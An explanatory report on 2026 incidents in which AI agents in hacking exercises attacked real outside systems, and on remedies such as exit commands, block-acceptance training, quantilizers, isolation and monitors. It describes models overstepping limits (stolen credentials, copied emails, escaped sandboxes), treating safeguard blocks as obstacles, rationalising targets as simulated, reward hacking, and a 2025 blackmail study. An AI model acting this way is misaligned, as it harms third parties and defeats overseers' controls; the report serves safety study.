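GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 might well have tried an easier attack. The low scores of the newest Claude models are also hard to interpret, because those models suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its score of 32 per cent may not predict what it would do on the real internet.

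### How newer models behaved in Anthropic's replications

Anthropic also replayed the critical points in its own transcripts with other models. This table gives the share of replays in which a model did not go ahead on its next turn.

| Model | As Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan | As the research model was about to attack its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 23% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 80% | About 25% |
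| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | About 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | About 85% | About 75% |

Given the same evidence, most models were much more cautious about the PyPI plan than Mythos 5, so the evidence alone did not make its mistake inevitable. Newer models did less well in the second column. Opus 5 held back in every replay of the first case but almost never in the second, where the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85 per cent of the time. As with the Opus 4.7 replays, most of the models were continuing a transcript they had not written.

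Anthropic's simulated hacking tasks avoided this problem by starting each model from the beginning. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. In 76 per cent of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. It never took a severely harmful action while writing that both were real.

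Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after saying that the environment was simulated. They concluded this less often than Mythos 5 did, and were less likely to do serious harm after concluding it. Both differences count in their favour, although the environments in these tests were simulated.

These models did serious harm only when they said that nothing was real, but this is a reliable safeguard only if such statements are usually accurate and come before the decision to attack. Mythos 5's record gives reasons to doubt both. Models also sometimes say they are in a simulation during ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found this in 0.76 per cent of the traffic it examined from its own staff's use. They recommend that testers count harmful behaviour as evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

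### The opposite pattern in 2025

Earlier research had found the reverse. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 handled email for a fictional company and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs when it said the scenario was real, but in under 7 per cent when it said it was being tested.

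The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the belief that "this isn't real" had different implications in the two settings. A model that notices an implausibly convenient affair may suspect that someone is testing its ethics, which is a reason to behave well. In a hacking exercise, where the assignment is to attack simulated systems, the same belief implies that the attack is allowed. The incentives also differed, since blackmail is pointless if the threat of shutdown is fictional, but a flag counts towards the score even if the rest of the scenario is made up.

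Neither comparison shows that the belief caused the behaviour. In both, researchers sorted runs by what the model had said, and a model already inclined to attack may be more likely to call its target simulated. The experiments that edited a model's evidence or thoughts are better tests of causation. In those experiments, telling the research model that its situation was real changed its behaviour completely, while realism cues barely affected what Mythos 5 did.

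### Honest mistake, motivated reasoning or indifference

The most charitable explanation is that both models made an honest mistake, but this fits the research model better than Mythos 5. Both had a false prompt and had been trained largely on simulations, and the research model had also found some puzzling evidence. If they were only mistaken, clearer evidence should have changed what they believed and then what they did. That is roughly what happened with the research model once it plainly stated in its reasoning that the company was real. Mythos 5 became more confident that it was in a simulation as the evidence against this grew, and it kept attacking even when it said that the target might be real.

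Motivated reasoning accounts for the one-sided errors, the greater candour in private notes and the way Mythos 5 revised its 5 per cent estimate. It would also explain why the bluntest statement was the most effective, since it left the least room for an excuse. But a strong first impression can also make someone misread later evidence, even without a motive. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could reverse the incentive by giving a model an exercise that it could complete only if a system were real. A model with a motive should then be too quick to see signs that the system is real. There is a hint of this in Claude Opus 4.7, which readily accepted that its target was real after deciding that a real company could be part of the exercise.

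Perhaps Mythos 5 didn't much care whether its target was real. In five places, it responded to signs that the target was real by noting that its next step would work either way. These remarks are weak evidence because none of those steps was harmful, but its actions in the replays are also consistent with indifference. So is the British finding that models explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked, which left no written concern to rationalise in the other runs.

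But Mythos 5 can't have been completely indifferent, because it abandoned its original plan after reading a line of text that identified the host as real. It behaved more like an agent that gives some weight to harming strangers, but so little that it stops only when it is nearly certain the target is real. By the arithmetic of the flag example, an agent that continues when it thinks a target is equally likely to be real or simulated treats an attack on a real company as no worse than losing one flag. Such an agent has little reason to investigate whether the target is real, and Mythos 5 never tested its surroundings systematically.

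The best explanation therefore differs between the models. The research model seems to have cared whether its target was real but judged the evidence with a bias towards continuing. Mythos 5 showed a stronger bias and much less concern about being wrong. Both explanations assume that a model has a settled belief about whether its target is real, which may be too simple. Mythos 5 gave different answers to an operator, in a private note, and after a compaction, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

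### Why Anthropic withdrew its July account

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and published its first account a week later. That account relied mainly on the models' chain of thought, which regularly described the internet as a simulation, so Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic was also cautiously optimistic that more advanced models behaved better, because the newest of the three had stopped.

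The July account included evidence against its own explanation, reporting that Mythos 5 had recognised what publishing the package would mean on the real internet and had then "convinced itself" otherwise. On 31 August, Anthropic named motivated reasoning and recklessness as likely failures, but said it still didn't know how far the models had realised they were online or knowingly disregarded the signs.

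The September experiments undermined both parts of the July account. Fresh copies of the models recognised evidence that the originals had explained away, and the research model's decision to stop turned out to be rare. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It attributes the error to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. It has not withdrawn the finding that the models were still trying to solve their exercises, and it found no sign of any other goal.

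METR has agreed to review Anthropic's four incidents independently. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. By early December 2026, METR had not published its findings. It did publish a separate review on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a broader company document, relying on that document alone. For now, most of the evidence about what these two models believed comes from Anthropic, which built them, although it has released the PyPI transcript so that others can check its analysis.

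## Making boundaries hold when the model cannot tell

Some remedies would protect other people's systems even if models never got better at telling a test from reality. Developers can change how a model acts when it mistakes one for the other, or testers can keep those systems out of its reach.

### Acting as if every target were real

A model could treat every system that its task doesn't name as real and owned by someone who hasn't agreed to take part. It might still believe it was in a simulation, but it would no longer count that belief as a reason to attack. In the expected-cost calculation for the flag, it would set the chance that an unnamed system is real at 100 per cent, whatever the evidence.

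The rule would probably have helped most with Anthropic's internal research model. That model usually said it would not take its next step against a real target, but then continued, arguing that the target was simulated. The rule would make that argument irrelevant. When researchers wrote into the model's reasoning that the situation was real, it stopped every time.

Claude Mythos 5 is a harder case. It had written that publishing malicious code on the real PyPI would be wrong, so a rule to assume that targets are real would have ruled out its plan. But in replays by Anthropic and AISI, it often attacked even after acknowledging that its targets might be real, and an assumption can't restrain a model that gives it so little weight. Telling Mythos 5 not to attack worked much better in AISI's replays, which suggests training the rule into models as a prohibition rather than a belief.

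The part of the rule about consent matters as much as the part about reality. Claude Opus 4.7 already thought the company it attacked was real, so "act as if it is real" would have changed nothing. For the rule to make a difference, the model would also have had to assume that the company had not agreed to the attack. The rule would have done little for OpenAI's agents, because it is meant for agents that are unsure, and they mostly knew that Hugging Face was out of scope.

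Testers have a reason to dislike the rule, since they want to know the most a model could do for an attacker. A model that holds back during a test would look less dangerous than it is, and someone who later removed its restraint would find abilities the test had missed.

The objection is strong against a model that hesitates to attack anything, but much weaker against this version of the rule, which lets the agent attack every target the task names. Suppose an agent could solve all 100 exercises in a test, but five of them only through a system that the task doesn't name. The rule would lower its score from 100 to 95. If the agent says why it stopped, the testers can see that it declined those five rather than failed them, and can rerun them with a wider scope.

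The rule is harder to apply to exercises that test whether the agent can find the targets. Testers could name a range of network addresses instead of individual machines. In the PyPI case, the designers may have intended an attack through a software package. To allow it under the rule, they would have had to build a simulated registry and tell the agent that the registry was in scope.

The rule offers no protection against a user who names a victim's system and falsely claims to have permission.

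### A permitted way to stop

Anthropic's research model lost its target partway through the exercise, and nothing in its instructions covered that situation. In one set of replays, Anthropic changed the instructions to let a model end the task with a particular command if it believed a failure in its environment had made the task impossible. The model had to give a valid reason, and it would lose nothing by stopping.

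The model took this exit in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target had vanished. In replays from later, when it was deliberating about whether the internet was real, it took the exit only 40 per cent of the time, even with ten turns.

Anthropic infers that the model was at least somewhat reluctant to engage systems that might be real. The 40 per cent figure supports that better than the 100 per cent figure, because when the target vanished the model had not yet come across anyone else's systems. The earlier result shows that the model would give up an impossible task if told it was allowed to.

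The later figure may understate how well an exit would work. By that point in the transcript, the model had taken more than 100 actions since losing its target, and the edited instructions made it look as if the model had already ignored the exit many times. In a live run with the exit available from the start, the model would probably have left long before questions about the internet appeared in the transcript.

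A model that was simply maximising its score would also have ignored the exit. In the worked example, crossing the boundary on the hard task is worth 50 points before effort, and stopping is worth nothing even when it carries no penalty. Without the exit, the research model may have kept going because it took stopping to be forbidden or shameful, or because it had never considered stopping. In any of these cases, one sentence in the instructions offering an exit could prevent an attack.

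Rewarding a model for stopping can make it abandon difficult tasks that developers want it to attempt. If stopping earned 10 points and success 100, a model maximising its expected score would abandon any task it had less than a 10 per cent chance of solving. To compete with a boundary crossing worth 50 points, stopping would have to earn more than 50, and the model would then abandon every task it had less than an even chance of solving. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task, and it considers that kind of persistence crucial for solving complex problems.

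An exit also has to work. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its impossible task eight times, but the command didn't work. This was the easiest failure to prevent in any of the incidents, since the testers could have tried the command themselves before the run.

The main drawback is that some models will quit too early. Almost a fifth of the episodes of biased reasoning that Anthropic found in Mythos 5's training involved an invented excuse to give up, so requiring a reason helps only if someone checks it. If 30 tasks in 100 are impossible and a model wrongly quits 5 per cent of the rest, the testers lose three or four results, which is a small loss when the alternative is an agent searching for another way in.

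### Training a model to accept a block

Developers can also teach a model when to stop. Anthropic takes an ordinary training task, changes it so that a legitimate obstacle makes it impossible, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Because the designers know which tasks are impossible, they can reward stopping on those without rewarding it on tasks that are merely hard.

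Rewarding the model for accepting a block reverses what happens on a task that is impossible by accident. On the timestamp task, the rare attempts that used a shortcut had a large advantage because all the others failed. Suppose that in 10 of 100 attempts at one of Anthropic's altered tasks, the model accepts the block and scores 1, while the other 90 attempts score 0. The average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so accepting the block has an advantage of 3, and training makes it more common. Attempts to get round the block have an advantage of about −0.33, so training makes them rarer.

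Anthropic had a few early tasks of this kind when it was training Mythos 5. It trained one version with them and one without. It released the one without because it wasn't sure that the tasks were well made, had little evidence that they helped, and had some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Staff found the released version much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and its scores were close to those of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

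Those tests did not include the conditions that led to the incidents, so Anthropic was weighing a benefit to users that its staff could feel against a loss of safety that its tests were unlikely to detect.

Later experiments changed its view. The researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further on a wider range of alignment tasks. They then tested it in simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, and an AI grader scored it from 1 (best) to 10.

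| Version of Mythos 5 | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Midway through training | 5.2 | 6 |
| Released model | 4.1 | 4 |
| Trained on more alignment tasks | 2.8 | 2 |

The released model improved by 1.1 points over the rest of its training, and the version with more alignment tasks improved by 2.4. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake caused by imperfect information. It no longer believes the tasks were particularly responsible for the laziness, and thinks their removal probably contributed to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned compared with newer models. It says it won't accept this sort of compromise in more powerful models.

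The experiment supports using more of this training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the tasks about accepting a block, because the wider set may have included other tasks. The original comparison is also harder to interpret because the version Anthropic released was also trained with a reward that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Human penetration testers are supposed to ask when they are unsure about scope, so this penalty may have discouraged a useful habit, though Anthropic doesn't say this.

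A model that scores low for biased reasoning can still behave badly. Claude Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 on a similar test at the end of its training, yet took a severely harmful action in 31 per cent of Anthropic's simulated hacking runs.

OpenAI plans comparable changes. It intends to use reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour across its reinforcement learning, and to set thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run. It is also adding material about unauthorised access and harm to third parties to the text used earlier in training.

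### Optimising less hard

The theorists who predicted that optimisers would cross boundaries also looked for agents that optimise less. Their best-known proposals are satisficing, impact penalties and quantilizers, which address the premise that an agent always takes the best-scoring action.

The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people choose. A satisficer stops searching once it finds an option that is good enough. In the easier version of the worked example, the intended route scores 85 against a threshold of 80, so the agent has no need to look further. But capturing a flag is all or nothing. If the task is impossible by the permitted route and only a captured flag counts as good enough, breaking in may be the only option that qualifies. A satisficer would then behave exactly like a maximiser, unless its designers also counted an honest report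 of failure as good enough. Even when several options pass the threshold, satisficing doesn't rule out the dangerous ones.

An impact penalty subtracts points for how much the agent changes the world:

value = reward − λ × impact

Here λ sets how heavily impact counts. Designers usually measure impact against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. They don't have to list every forbidden act, so the agent can't escape the penalty by finding a similar act that isn't on the list. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a version in 2018 in which impact depends on how many situations the agent makes harder to reach, so breaking a vase counts for more than moving it. In another version, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, impact depends on how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals.

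These measures would have penalized different actions in the 2026 break-ins. A penalty for irreversible changes would have been small when Opus 4.7 copied 433 email addresses, because copying them left the company's database unchanged, even though people lost privacy. The penalty would have been larger for the account it deleted. Turner's measure might have caught the theft of credentials, because credentials let an agent do many things it could not do before.

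Impact penalties have a more serious weakness when a model can't recognise a test. If the agent estimates its own impact and thinks a company is simulated, it will conclude that attacking the company affects nobody. The designers could count changes to simulated systems too, but then the penalty would also apply to breaking into the machine the agent was supposed to attack.

### Quantilizers

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a source the designers trust, such as careful human testers, would choose each plan. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the top plans that together make up a fraction *q* of the total probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its original probability.

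Suppose careful testers facing a very hard exercise chose among four plans 1,000 times. They would report failure 500 times (score 0), try the intended route 450 times (score 2), use an unusual but permitted method 49 times (score 20), and attack a stranger's system once (score 50). A maximiser always attacks the stranger's system. A quantilizer with *q* at 10 per cent keeps the 100 highest-scoring choices, which are the one attack, the 49 uses of an unusual method and 50 of the attempts at the intended route.

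| Fraction kept (*q*) | Chance of attacking the stranger | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitates the testers) | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 1% | 11.3 |
| 1% | 10% | 23 |
| 0.1% (same as a maximiser here) | 100% | 50 |

At 10 per cent, the agent scores about six times as well as the testers and is ten times as likely to attack. The general result is that no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. It follows that, for any harm measured as a cost of zero or more:

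expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of the base distribution

This holds even if the designers never thought of the particular harm, and whether or not the agent thinks its target is real. In this example, an agent convinced that a stranger's server is simulated still chooses the attack only 1 per cent of the time, because careful testers almost never choose it.

But this guarantee is weak if the base distribution is harmful, because it multiplies that harm. If the testers attacked strangers in 1 per cent of cases instead of 0.1 per cent, the same quantilizer would do so in 10 per cent. A base distribution that a model had learned from records of its own reward hacking would be worse still. The number of attacks also grows with the number of agents, so 20,000 agents with a 1 per cent chance each would produce about 200 attacks.

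Long tasks are the greatest difficulty, because the guarantee applies to a whole plan but an agent usually chooses one step at a time. Suppose an attack takes five steps, and careful testers would take each of them 1 time in 100, completing the attack once in 10 billion attempts. A quantilizer that picks each step separately from the best tenth could take each one 1 time in 10. It would then complete the attack once in 100,000 attempts, which is 100,000 times as often as the testers. Applying the method to whole plans avoids this, but the designers would then need to know how likely a careful tester was to follow any given sequence of actions, and these sequences can be long (Mythos 5's run on PyPI lasted 1,881 actions).

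A quantilizer also gives up some skill by design, so it is a poor choice for measuring the most a model can do. It is better suited to ordinary work, where imitating a good professional and doing somewhat better is often enough.

### How testing has changed

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have put most of their effort into the tests themselves.

| | Internet access | Checks on tasks | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
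| OpenAI | No live access in frontier training | Tries to repair faulty training tasks | Monitors read models' reasoning and actions, and staff can halt jobs |
| Anthropic | None by default in hacking tests | Testers should confirm that each task is solvable | Classifiers block an action, end the run and alert a person |
| AISI | Only where staff can justify it | Extra checks that the intended route works | New monitors will flag or block actions during a run |

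Checking that tasks can be solved removes one of the main reasons agents looked elsewhere, but it takes a lot of work. In April 2026, before it had discovered any of its incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for faults such as broken tasks and opportunities for reward hacking. Even then, some flawed environments stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Developers still need some impossible tasks to test and train how models react to them, and the safe place to run those is a sealed simulation.

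Anthropic now asks the outside organisations that test its unreleased models to write scope boundaries as instructions. A prompt should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the isolation fails. This change takes almost no effort, and replays with reminders and explicit prohibitions suggest that it would help considerably.

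Isolation has become much stricter. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now train with a stored version of the web. Training stops automatically if monitors detect a model reaching the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Anthropic wants its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape under close human supervision before they rely on the sandbox.

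AISI faces a harder trade-off because it wants to keep some of the realism that internet access gives its tests. It had judged the risk of that access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. All its other tests already used detailed network controls, and it is now building them into its hacking exercises too.

### Monitors that share the model's mistake

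A monitor can stop an agent that has misjudged its target if the monitor doesn't make the same mistake. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, on the records of its incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

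Removing the reasoning does not always help. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model wrote in its reasoning about the harm it had done. Running one monitor with the reasoning and another without it should therefore catch more than either alone.

Anthropic also tested a classifier from its coding product that reviews each proposed action. It would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's, possibly because the classifier was instructed to allow the intended activities of hacking exercises. When blocked in a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally dropped its attack on the real company, apparently because it treated the block as information about what it was allowed to do. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again, which suggests that it treated the block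 as an obstacle.

The monitor's speed matters too. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a problem. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and stops models if the system itself fails. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Opus 4.7 moved much faster, downloading its victim's user list within about 50 actions of finding the company, which would have taken roughly 15 to 50 minutes at an even pace. An alert 30 minutes after detection might have come too late, so fast attacks call for monitors that block an action before it runs.

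All this has slowed development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, attributed the company's tighter safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model might cross its "critical" threshold for hacking ability. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reported that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models due for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its training, as well as outside hacking tests of its unreleased models.

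### Containment or good behaviour

AISI concludes that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". The argument is especially strong for models in development. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that such models may not have finished their safety and alignment training, so developers can't assume they will behave well. Testers also need to study badly behaved models, and can do so safely only if the sandbox holds whatever the model tries to do.

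Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, but also says that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail". OpenAI's experience since the summer supports this. After the company began strengthening its research systems, a research model still gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It then had its strongest models attack the new defences. Among other weaknesses, they found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. No one can be sure that they found every weakness.

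Containment and good behaviour protect best when they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose isolation fails in 1 run in 1,000, and a model attacks someone in 5 per cent of the runs where it can. If a careless setting causes the failures, as in Anthropic's incidents, about 1 run in 20,000 ends in an attack. But if the model itself breaks the isolation, as OpenAI's agents did, isolation fails mostly in runs where the model is already trying to get its answer elsewhere, and the rate of attacks could approach 1 in 1,000. Training that makes a model less inclined to get round a block therefore improves containment as well as the model's behaviour outside it.

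OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out different safeguards for each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI focuses on containing models in sandboxes. Before and during use by its own staff, it tests a model's alignment and monitors the model closely. After release, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wants these documents to become full safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those in aviation and nuclear power, but concedes that making them equally rigorous will be difficult.

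After release, developers have to rely less on sandboxes and more on the agent's own caution, because customers want agents that can use live websites and change real files. An agent can't book a flight on an offline copy of the web. Monitors can still block some of its actions, but no sandbox separates it from other people's systems, so much depends on whether it stops when it isn't sure it has permission.
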